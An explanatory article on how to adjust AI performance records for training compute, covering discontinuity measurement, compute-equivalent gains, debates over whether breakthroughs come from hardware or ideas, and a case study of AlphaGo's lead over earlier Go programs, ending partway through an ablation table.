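# Compute-adjusted versus raw performance in judging AI breakthroughs

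## What does it mean to adjust an AI record for compute?

Researchers often track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by plotting the best performance any system has reached on a task, such as playing Go or answering exam questions, against the date. Some of these curves have sudden jumps. A jump can come from a better method, from a larger computer running much the same method, or from a mixture, and the curve looks the same in each case. Adjusting the record for computing power, or compute, means estimating how much of the performance came from the extra computing and subtracting that part.

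Adjusting for compute matters most to people forecasting takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and how abrupt it might be. They define its starting point differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and stops when it could automate all of them. Takeoff can be fast without a jump in any curve, since a smooth curve can be steep. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 15% chance of a takeoff of under a year even if progress stays continuous. Still, past jumps are among the few things forecasters can examine, and it matters whether they came from ideas or from hardware.

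### Compute and ratings

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "compute" to mean the chips, software and infrastructure that AI developers need, and note that it can also mean the chips alone or the speed at which they calculate. The useful quantity for comparing two systems is the total number of arithmetic operations each one uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 28 hours to perform 10^20 FLOP and almost four months to perform 10^22 FLOP.

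Anyone adjusting a record for compute has to choose which compute to remove, because both training and inference compute can raise performance. Developers use training compute once, to produce a system. They or their users then use inference compute each time the system plays a move or answers a question. According to Bengio and colleagues, the gains of the past decade came largely from bigger training runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the main training run and from letting models work longer on each question.

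Performance needs a scale as well. Games have the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for human chess players. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game on average, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within a pool of players who have played each other or common opponents. Differences in test scores are harder to interpret. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that moving from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than moving from 89% to 94%, although both gains are about five percentage points.

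### Jumps measured in years

A raw series shows the best performance at each date, regardless of the resources used to achieve it. Whether a new point counts as a jump depends on the trend before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is a long-running project to collect such jumps from the history of technology and help judge whether AI is likely to see one. The research group measures each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

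AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size of a discontinuity by dividing the new step by the previous yearly rate, then subtracting the years since the last record. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a discontinuity.

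AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. The ten-year threshold is a convention, and the result depends heavily on the researcher's view of the earlier trend. The group treats trends as linear or exponential, requires at least two earlier points, and takes the average rate between the first and last points of the period it judges relevant. It calls a discontinuity robust only if the new point clearly departs from an established pattern. By April 2020, AI Impacts had found ten events with a robust discontinuity of more than a century on at least one measure, and 53 events with smaller or less robust discontinuities. Because the researchers had looked for abrupt cases, these counts do not show how common jumps are.

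AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies the same test to real Elo data, using the top rating on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays chess programs against one another. No jump between 1984 and 2018 reached ten years. A four-year jump stands out in 2008, when some programs on the list began running on a faster computer just as a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. AI Impacts attributes the jump partly to the new hardware and partly to better software. Separating the two effects requires a model of how much the hardware alone would have raised the rating.

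### A straight-line model

The simplest such model is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

S = k·log10(F) + b

S is performance, F is compute, and k is the number of points S gains from a tenfold increase in compute. b is the quality of the software, meaning algorithms and training data. A rise in b over time is software progress, which many papers call algorithmic progress. Because of the logarithm, each further gain takes more compute. Going from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP adds as many points as going from 10^20 to 10^21, but takes ten times as many extra operations.

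*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to relate training compute to a single capability score derived from 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled version of that score. The paper's equation uses natural logarithms, so multiplying its k by 2.3 gives the k in the form above.

In an invented example, an old game-playing program has an Elo rating of 2,000 and took 10^20 FLOP to train. A new program, released in the same year, has a rating of 2,700 and took 10^22 FLOP. Both use the same compute on each move. The return k is 200 points. Before the new program's release, the best rating had been rising by 50 points a year among programs that all took about 10^20 FLOP to train.

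The raw jump is 700 points, or 14 years of progress at the earlier rate, so it passes the ten-year test. In a match, the new program should score about 98% against the old one. But it also used a hundred times the training compute, and the model predicts that the old method would have gained 2 × 200 = 400 points from those two tenfold steps alone. The residual, the part of the gain that extra compute does not account for, is 300 points. That equals six years of progress, so the jump fails the ten-year test once it is adjusted for compute.

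One adjusts a whole series by subtracting the correction, k·log10(F/10^20), from each record's rating. The compute-adjusted series gives the rating that each program would have had at 10^20 FLOP. The old program stays at 2,000 and the new one comes down to 2,300, so b has risen from −2,000 to −1,700. The 300-point difference is meaningful, but the negative values themselves are not, because they are what the lines would give for a system trained with a single operation.

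### Higher performance or less compute

If we plot performance against compute, each method has its own line, and the better method's line lies above and to the left. The vertical distance between the lines is the gain in performance at equal compute, here 300 points. The horizontal distance is the reduction in compute at equal performance. The old method would need 700/200 = 3.5 tenfold increases in compute to go from 2,000 to 2,700 by compute alone, which would take it to 10^23.5 FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10^23. The new program reached 2,700 with 10^22 FLOP. The old method would therefore need 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much compute to match the new one, and this ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. In general it equals 10^(Δb/k), where Δb is the change in b.

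| | Training compute (FLOP) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 10^20 | 2,000 |
| New program | 10^22 | 2,700 |
| Old method, given the new program's compute | 10^22 | 2,400 |
| Old method, scaled up to the new program's rating | 10^23.5 | 2,700 |
| New method, given the old program's compute | 10^20 | 2,300 |
| New method, scaled down to the old program's rating | 10^18.5 | 2,000 |

Only the top two rows of the table are observations. The other four are predictions from the model.

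Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measure two systems trained with the same compute C, one without the improvement and one with it. They then estimate C', the compute at which the unimproved system would have done as well as the improved one, and divide C' by C. For the invented programs, C is 10^22 FLOP, the two measurements are 2,400 and 2,700, and C' is 10^23.5 FLOP, so the gain is about 32. They wanted a common measure for improvements that other researchers had tested on quite different benchmarks, and the horizontal reading supplies one. Stretching or squeezing the performance scale would change the 300-point difference but not the factor of 32, which depends only on which systems perform equally well.

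Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has limits. An improvement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help with many tasks, while an improvement such as access to a calculator may help with only a few.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the vertical shift a performance effect. They call the horizontal shift an access effect, because a lower cost lets more developers reach a given level of performance. Their horizontal axis is money, so both cheaper chips and better algorithms move the line. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what is in a photograph, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That drop reflects changes in both hardware prices and software, whereas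 measuring compute in FLOP would leave prices out. An essay from the research group Epoch AI gives an example of the vertical shift by comparing two OpenAI models at equal training compute. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than the much older GPT-3.

Effective compute is the compute a system actually used, multiplied by its compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. With the old program's method as the reference, the new program's effective compute is 10^22 × 32, or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the old method's line gives a rating of 2,700 at that compute. With the new program's own method as the reference, its effective compute is just 10^22 FLOP, so the figure means little without a stated reference.

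Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition fell by a factor of 25. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which they describe as more speculative than the rest of their paper. This figure estimates how much the models of 2012 would have had to be scaled up, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas, to match those of 2018. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does the same calculation with yearly rates. Training compute for notable frontier models had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given performance had been falling about threefold a year, so effective training compute was rising more than tenfold a year.

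### When adjustment makes a jump larger

Adjusting for compute can also enlarge a jump. Suppose the new program had scored only 2,050, but with 10^17 FLOP. In the raw series, that is one year of ordinary progress. Adjusted to 10^20 FLOP, its rating is 2,650, which is 650 points above the old program and a discontinuity of 13 years. A chart of raw records would omit a program that only equalled the old record, even if it used a tiny fraction of the compute.

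Later AI systems often match an earlier result with less compute, a gain that a raw series of best performances leaves out. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a network called EfficientNet could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the neural-network boom in 2012, with 44 times less training compute. AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go with eight times less compute about a year later. When OpenAI retrained OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, it needed five times less compute for the same performance after two months. The Go and Dota figures each come from a single research group over a short period, so they are not comparable with the image-recognition figure as rates of progress.

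Adjusting for compute can also make a jump larger when measured in years, because it can lower the earlier rate of progress. In the invented case, the earlier programs all used the same compute, so the 50 points a year came entirely from software. If their compute had instead grown tenfold every five years, it would have supplied 40 of the 50 points, leaving 10 for software. The raw jump would still be 14 years, but the 300-point residual would now equal 30 years of progress at the adjusted rate. The event would then pass the ten-year test more easily than it did on the raw figures. The earlier trend has to be adjusted along with the new point, because otherwise the number of years comes from dividing an adjusted gain by a raw rate.

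Small residuals also call for caution because measured efficiency gains probably miss the largest ones. Hernandez and Brown argue that this happens because the first system to reach a given level has no earlier equal to be compared with. Scaling up DQN, a learning system from 2013, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo or more. Researchers can seldom observe such a gain, so they have to extrapolate from the slope of the old method's results, far past its largest run.

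### What the model assumes

The calculation treats the slope, k, as known. The result depends heavily on k, which determines both how many points to subtract and how much compute each remaining point is worth. If the two programs' ratings and training budgets stayed the same but a tenfold increase in compute returned 100 points instead of 200, compute would account for 200 of the 700 points. The residual would be 500 points, or ten years, and the compute-equivalent gain would be 100,000. With k at 300, the residual would fall to 100 points, or two years, and the gain to about 2.

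One old program and one new one are not enough to estimate k. Compute and methods improved together across the field, so Ho and colleagues estimate k within families of models that share algorithms and data but differ in training compute.

The model also assumes that the lines are parallel, so a better method changes b but not k. Ho and colleagues adopt this assumption because they lack the data to test it in detail, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report experiments in which it fails. A method that violates the assumption is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. If the new program still scores 2,700 at 10^22 FLOP but its method has a k of 250, its advantage over the old method is a factor of 10 for a system trained with 10^20 FLOP, 32 at 10^22 and 100 at 10^24.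 The division of the raw jump between compute and method also becomes ambiguous, because it depends on which change comes first. Compute accounts for 400 of the 700 points if the old program is scaled up before the method changes, and 500 if the method changes first.

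## Why do some researchers say breakthroughs are mostly bought with compute?

Researchers who credit compute for most breakthroughs are making a claim about what would have happened otherwise. They think an older system with the newer one's computing budget would have done nearly as well. The full argument runs as follows:

1. With a given method, performance rises smoothly with the logarithm of compute.
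2. The celebrated system used far more compute than its predecessors.
3. The predecessors would have come close to its performance if they had had that much compute.
4. So the jump in performance records a jump in spending, not in ideas.

In terms of the straight-line model, F jumped and b barely moved.

Estimates for AI as a whole give this view some support. *AI Progress = Leaderboards + Compute + Data + Algorithms* quotes one expert's judgement, that of Michael Witbrock, a manager at IBM Research, who attributed about two-thirds of a decade's advances to processing power, 20% to bigger datasets and 10% to better algorithms. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) compares an index of machine-learning performance with measures of hardware and human work, and finds that hardware growth was the dominant factor but that human researchers also made a real contribution.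 Neither estimate shows what caused a particular breakthrough, because a field could advance mostly through hardware and still owe its biggest jumps to ideas.

### Testing each step

Smooth returns to compute are the easiest part of the argument to check. A researcher trains one method at several sizes, fits a line to the results of the smaller runs and checks whether the largest run falls on it. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* observed that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably in many areas, but that massive compute sometimes just exposed the shortcomings of current algorithms. The trend has to hold across the whole range of compute between the two systems being compared.

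If the developer publishes enough detail, simple arithmetic is enough to check that the new system used more compute. For AlexNet, OpenAI multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them, and got about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. A second estimate, based on two graphics chips running for five to six days at an assumed third of their peak speed, gave 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

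Companies now rarely publish such details, and not all the figures that have emerged fit the argument. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI notes. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that, since Anthropic said only "most", the very largest Claude models may have used more. Even so, when a model with a smaller final training run sets a new record, the size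 of that run cannot explain the record.

Researchers rarely test whether the older methods would have come close. They would have to train the older method with the newer system's compute, retune it for the larger scale and find enough extra data. That could cost as much as the breakthrough itself, and at best it would produce a system about as good as one that already exists. Researchers usually extrapolate the old method's results instead, or run the new method on the old compute budget.

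Running the new method on the old budget takes much less compute, but it can mislead when the size of an improvement depends on scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each input. The design might be equivalent to having 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times the compute in a run of 10^25 FLOP. In an experiment at the smaller size, the new design would look almost worthless, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the old design would have done about as well at the larger size.

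The older method may also have been unable to use the extra machines. According to OpenAI's history of the field, most notable results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, because few groups had the infrastructure to train on more. Over the next two years, large runs used 10 to 100 chips, but returns diminished as researchers split the data across more of them. By 2017, techniques such as very large batches of training examples, along with specialised chips and faster connections between them, had greatly raised the limit. It seems fair to count those techniques as ideas, since a larger budget would have bought little without them.

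Even if compute explains the whole jump, we need budget and price records to show that spending jumped, because compute can also grow when operations get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs for recent language models have been climbing 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has been rising 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these imply growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. "Spending" is therefore a reasonable description of the gradual trend, although a better method may have persuaded companies to spend more.

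### Several states of the art

In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, set out an early framework for taking compute into account when judging AI progress. He thought that people arguing about the pace of AI rarely stated their theories precisely enough to test. He proposed that researchers track several "states of the art", each at a different level of resources. One record might show the best performance on an average consumer's computer, and another the best on the world's largest cluster. A breakthrough that appears only in the cluster's record is more likely to come from hardware, while one that appears in both probably reflects a better method.

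Brundage also argued that, other things being equal, a result represents more progress if it took less expert tuning. He cited DQN, which learned many Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game. He listed the availability of training data as another variable and suggested measuring research effort in years of work, adjusted for quality.

He describes four links between hardware and software. The "bought with compute" argument relies on the first, that faster hardware raises the performance of a given algorithm. The second is that faster hardware and better software can each make a system quicker at the same level of skill. The other two make the contributions of hardware and software hard to separate, because new software lets researchers use more hardware at once, and more hardware lets them run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

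The paper proposes a model but does not estimate it. Brundage cited a 2013 review by Katja Grace, which found that algorithms had contributed about 50–100% as much as hardware to performance in several domains. That is a much larger share than Witbrock's 10%. Brundage soon applied his approach to AlphaGo, but few others tried to model AI progress more generally. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, still described such modelling as a goal that "has seen few efforts", and called for models with several inputs, like the kind Brundage had proposed.

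### The 2018 compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, a pace that would have produced only a sixfold increase between 2012 and 2017. Better chips contributed, but the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

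OpenAI selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the most compute-intensive projects rather than typical ones. An appendix lists important results that needed little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used roughly 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the growth in compute to argue that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive soon, because compute was producing results and much more of it was coming. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that the same data could equally be a reason for pessimism, because if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much each increase was achieving.

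Suppose a measure of AI ability rose by 500 points over five years entirely because of increased compute. Under the straight-line model, if compute grew tenfold over that period, each tenfold increase adds 500 points. If it grew 100,000-fold, each tenfold increase adds only 100, and the next 500 points will take another 100,000-fold increase. Garfinkel doubted that such growth could last, so he expected progress to slow fairly soon. He noted that people in other fields usually treat rapidly growing research inputs as a bad sign. The standard example is drug development, where spending has grown exponentially while output has stayed steady.

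Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the largest AI experiments could keep growing before they became unaffordable. Their compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so their cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach $20 billion, roughly a big technology company's yearly research budget, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, in five to six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend to ten years in all.

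Carey also argued that, by a middling estimate, the trend would pass the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years within 3.5 years. That might be enough to match an adult if AI systems learned as efficiently as people do. Garfinkel's critics used this possibility to argue that compute could cross a decisive threshold before the money ran out. They added that, because nobody measures AI's ability very precisely, one could respond to the OpenAI data by raising one's estimate of that ability instead of lowering one's opinion of the algorithms. Garfinkel had anticipated the threshold argument. It requires a good estimate of the brain's computing needs, a forecast that such compute will be available in time, and a reason to think that having it would nearly suffice. He thought it very difficult to make all three convincing.

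Both camps could accept the same past returns to compute but disagreed about how long compute would keep growing and what it would reach before the growth stopped.

Compute growth has slowed since the 2018 estimates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's dashboard as updated in November 2026. Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 3,000 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had nearly eight years earlier. At the pace OpenAI reported, that increase would have taken a little over three years. Carey and Garfinkel were right that the growth would slow, but the slowdown in progress that Garfinkel expected has not followed. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a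 year for models without that kind of training. However, reasoning models use more compute on each answer, which training compute figures don't include.

### Operations, money and effort

So far "compute" has meant operations, but developers also use other resources to get a result. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* lists data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, hardware and development time among those that reports of AI performance usually leave out. Which resources to adjust a record for depends on what one wants to learn from it.

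| Measure | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Comparing two methods | Ignores what the operations cost |
| Money | Judging who can afford a result and how long growth can last | Depends on discounts and on who owns the chips |
| Chip-hours | Estimating operations when nobody has published a count | Chips differ in speed and spend time idle |
| Energy | Judging whether the power supply will limit growth | Newer chips do more with the same energy |
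| Data | Judging whether an older method could have used more compute | Quality varies, and some systems generate their own |
| Staff effort | Judging how much of a result came from human tuning | Skill is hard to count |

Money is a poor guide to how much computing took place. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final training run cost $35 million at Google's public rates, but only about $3 million at Google's likely internal cost. Chip-hours don't depend on prices, but they don't show how efficiently the chips were used. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in the main part of training, so one run could perform more than twice as many operations as another in the same number of chip-hours.

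Even an exact count of operations can miss differences in useful work. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while the chips' raw capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Whether a result counts as a jump can depend on the measure. In a hypothetical case, the cost of record-setting training runs has doubled every year while the price of an operation has stayed the same, so the number of operations per run has doubled every year too. Each doubling has added 60 points to the record. Last year's run cost $10 million and used 10^25 FLOP. This year's costs $20 million, which is on trend, but its developer has a new chip that performs 16 times as many operations per dollar. The run therefore uses 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 16 times the trend and four years ahead of it, and the record rises by 300 points.

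A researcher who adjusts for money expects 60 of the 300 points and might attribute the other 240 to better algorithms, while one who adjusts for operations expects all 300. In this case, compute explains the entire jump even though spending did not jump. The first three steps of the argument hold, but its conclusion is false.

### Failed and exploratory runs

Published compute figures usually cover only the released system's final training run. Before that, developers use compute to run experiments at various sizes, generate training data and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models.

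The estimate is rough. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The cost of the final runs is estimated from wide ranges, such as 40,000 to 100,000 chips for GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu later found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had published their accounts. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These figures are all shares of spending, and the final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

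Counting exploratory runs changes a comparison only if they make up a different share of each system's total compute. If both developers used ten times as much compute in total as in their final runs, the 100-fold gap between the two game-playing programs in the earlier example stays the same. If the old program's developers used only twice as much in total, the gap grows to 500-fold. At 200 points for each tenfold increase, compute would then account for 540 of the 700 points instead of 400, and the residual would fall from 300 to 160.

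That calculation overstates compute's contribution because it treats a failed experiment as if it had trained the final system. A failed run adds nothing directly to the final system's strength, although researchers may learn from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles in its model, where training compute raises an AI system's capabilities directly and experimental compute helps produce better algorithms.

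Anthropic's spending suggests how large the second role has become. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and speeds, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost between $120 million and $560 million, or about 1% to 6% of that bill. The compute behind a Claude model could therefore have grown a great deal without its final training run getting larger.

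In a newer form of the argument, compute also helps produce the ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. With the same labour, ten times the research compute would make software progress about 2.8 times faster. After accounting for the growth in Anthropic's research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below half.

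## Does AlphaGo's jump disappear once hardware is counted?

AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Earlier programs had played like strong amateurs, so people often cite AlphaGo as a sudden jump. But it also ran on far more hardware than its rivals. DeepMind's own measurements suggest that hardware accounts for between a third and three-quarters of the gap, depending mostly on how much doubling compute improved the older programs.

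### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and programmers never found a good formula for judging who is ahead. Monte Carlo tree search instead estimates a position's value by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end, called rollouts, and counting the share of wins. The program keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and runs more rollouts on those that have done well. *Learning to Play* (2026) traces random rollouts in Go back to 1993 and treats the addition of tree search in 2006 as the breakthrough. Crazy Stone, written by Rémi Coulom, was one of the first programs to use the method and was still among the strongest when AlphaGo appeared.

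AlphaGo keeps the tree search and adds two kinds of neural network, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Its training data came from 30 million games that the program played against itself.

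In each simulation, AlphaGo moves down the search tree by choosing the move with the highest Q + u at each step. Q is the move's average result so far. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus favours promising moves and shrinks as AlphaGo explores them. When the search reaches the end of a branch, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

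AlphaGo's neural networks were slow. The policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, while the simple pattern-matcher used in rollouts took 2 microseconds. DeepMind therefore ran the networks on graphics chips (GPUs), which perform many operations in parallel, and the rollouts on ordinary processors (CPUs). AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov, but each one took far more computation. Thompson, Ge and Manso estimate in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power to beat Lee Sedol.

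### Brundage's case for counting hardware

Between the two matches, Miles Brundage applied his idea of several "states of the art" to AlphaGo. His essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) points out that the largest version DeepMind tested ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, more than any other Go program he knew of had used. Additional hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional level. He wrote that with 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo would be only slightly ahead of Crazy Stone and Zen, another leading program. On this view, comparing the largest version with Crazy Stone means comparing the state of the art for very large computers with the state of the art for small ones.

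Brundage also thought the comparison left out the newest rivals. Facebook's darkforest, which used neural networks, had gained two or three dan in a few months and reached 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server. Dan are grades of skill, with one amateur dan worth about one handicap stone. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its author had added neural networks.

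Brundage also doesn't think the timing should have been a great surprise. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, a forecast Brundage counts as one year off. Brundage admits that progress slowed after 2011 and that an extrapolation made a year before AlphaGo would probably have given a later date.

He thought there was "probably some" gain on equivalent hardware, but that its size was unclear and certainly smaller than the raw gap. He suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen19X on a cluster like AlphaGo's, or comparing AlphaGo with darkforest on the same machines. He also wanted to adjust for data and effort, since DeepMind had a large collection of human games and a team of 15 to 20 people, while most rival programs were each written mainly by one or two people.

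Yamashita's forecast is weak evidence that hardware was responsible, because the trend he extrapolated also reflected better software. His near miss suggests that AlphaGo arrived roughly on schedule, but not why. A forecast based on hardware alone did much worse. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a thread on a computer Go mailing list, one contributor started from a 2008 match between the professional Kim Myungwan and MoGo, a search program running on a supercomputer. MoGo won 63% of games against a copy of itself with half the computation, an advantage of about half a stone. A full stone therefore required four times the compute, or about four years of improvement in chips. Kim thought a game in which he gave MoGo eight stones would be hard, so the contributor estimated that catching up would take 32 years, until about 2040.

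AlphaGo beat a professional seven years after that match. Eight fourfold increases in computing power multiply it by about 65,000, and AlphaGo's cluster cannot have been nearly that much faster than a 2008 supercomputer. If MoGo's gains from extra computing power are a fair guide, most of the difference came from better software.

### AlphaGo and its rivals on single machines

DeepMind ran a tournament close to the comparison Brundage wanted. Each program had up to five seconds per move. Every program except the distributed version of AlphaGo ran on a single machine with the same specifications, in the best configuration the program supported.

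| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |

Distributed AlphaGo, the version that played Fan Hui, was rated 1,211 Elo points above Crazy Stone. Running on a cluster instead of one machine accounted for 250 of those points, about a fifth. Single-machine AlphaGo was still 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, which also ran on one machine. It won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, and 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone had four handicap stones.

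The cluster might have contributed more if its machines had worked together better. One master machine held the search tree and sent positions out to the others. The cluster had 22 times as many GPUs as the single machine and 25 times as many CPUs, so its 250-point gain works out at about 55 points per doubling of hardware. On a single machine, going from 16 parallel search threads to 32 added 89 points. At that rate, a gain of 250 points would correspond to a speed-up of about seven times, well short of the 22-fold increase in GPUs. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) notes that nobody measured how much extra thinking time the cluster was worth.

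The machines were identical, but Crazy Stone could not use the GPUs, so the 961-point gap reflects a difference in available operations as well as in the programs. If a GPU of the time could perform 5 trillion operations a second and a CPU 40 billion, Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs had a peak of about 1.3 trillion operations a second. Single-machine AlphaGo had a peak of 42 trillion, about 33 times as many, and the cluster had 930 trillion, about 725 times as many. Chips varied and programs rarely reach their peak speed, so these ratios could be off by a factor of two or three.

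The version with one GPU, which Brundage singled out, is closer to a comparison on equal hardware. It was rated 2,181 in DeepMind's scaling tests, 252 points above Crazy Stone. That implies an expected score of 81%, a larger lead than "slightly" suggests. A second GPU raised the rating by 557 points to 2,738. Going from two GPUs to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added only another 430. More than half of the gain from amateur to professional level therefore came from the second GPU, probably because one GPU could not keep up with 40 search threads that all needed both networks. With two GPUs, which a small research group could afford, AlphaGo was already more than 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone, which by Brundage's test points to a better method.

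The ratings from the scaling tests and the main tournament may not be strictly comparable. The scaling tests allowed two seconds per move and the tournament allowed five, yet the eight-GPU version has a rating of 2,890 in both. Any mismatch would most affect the one-GPU version's 252-point lead.

### What the networks added

DeepMind also removed parts of AlphaGo while keeping the same machine and the same five seconds per move.

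| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Rollouts only, no networks | 1,457 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Policy and value networks, no rollouts | 2,177 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
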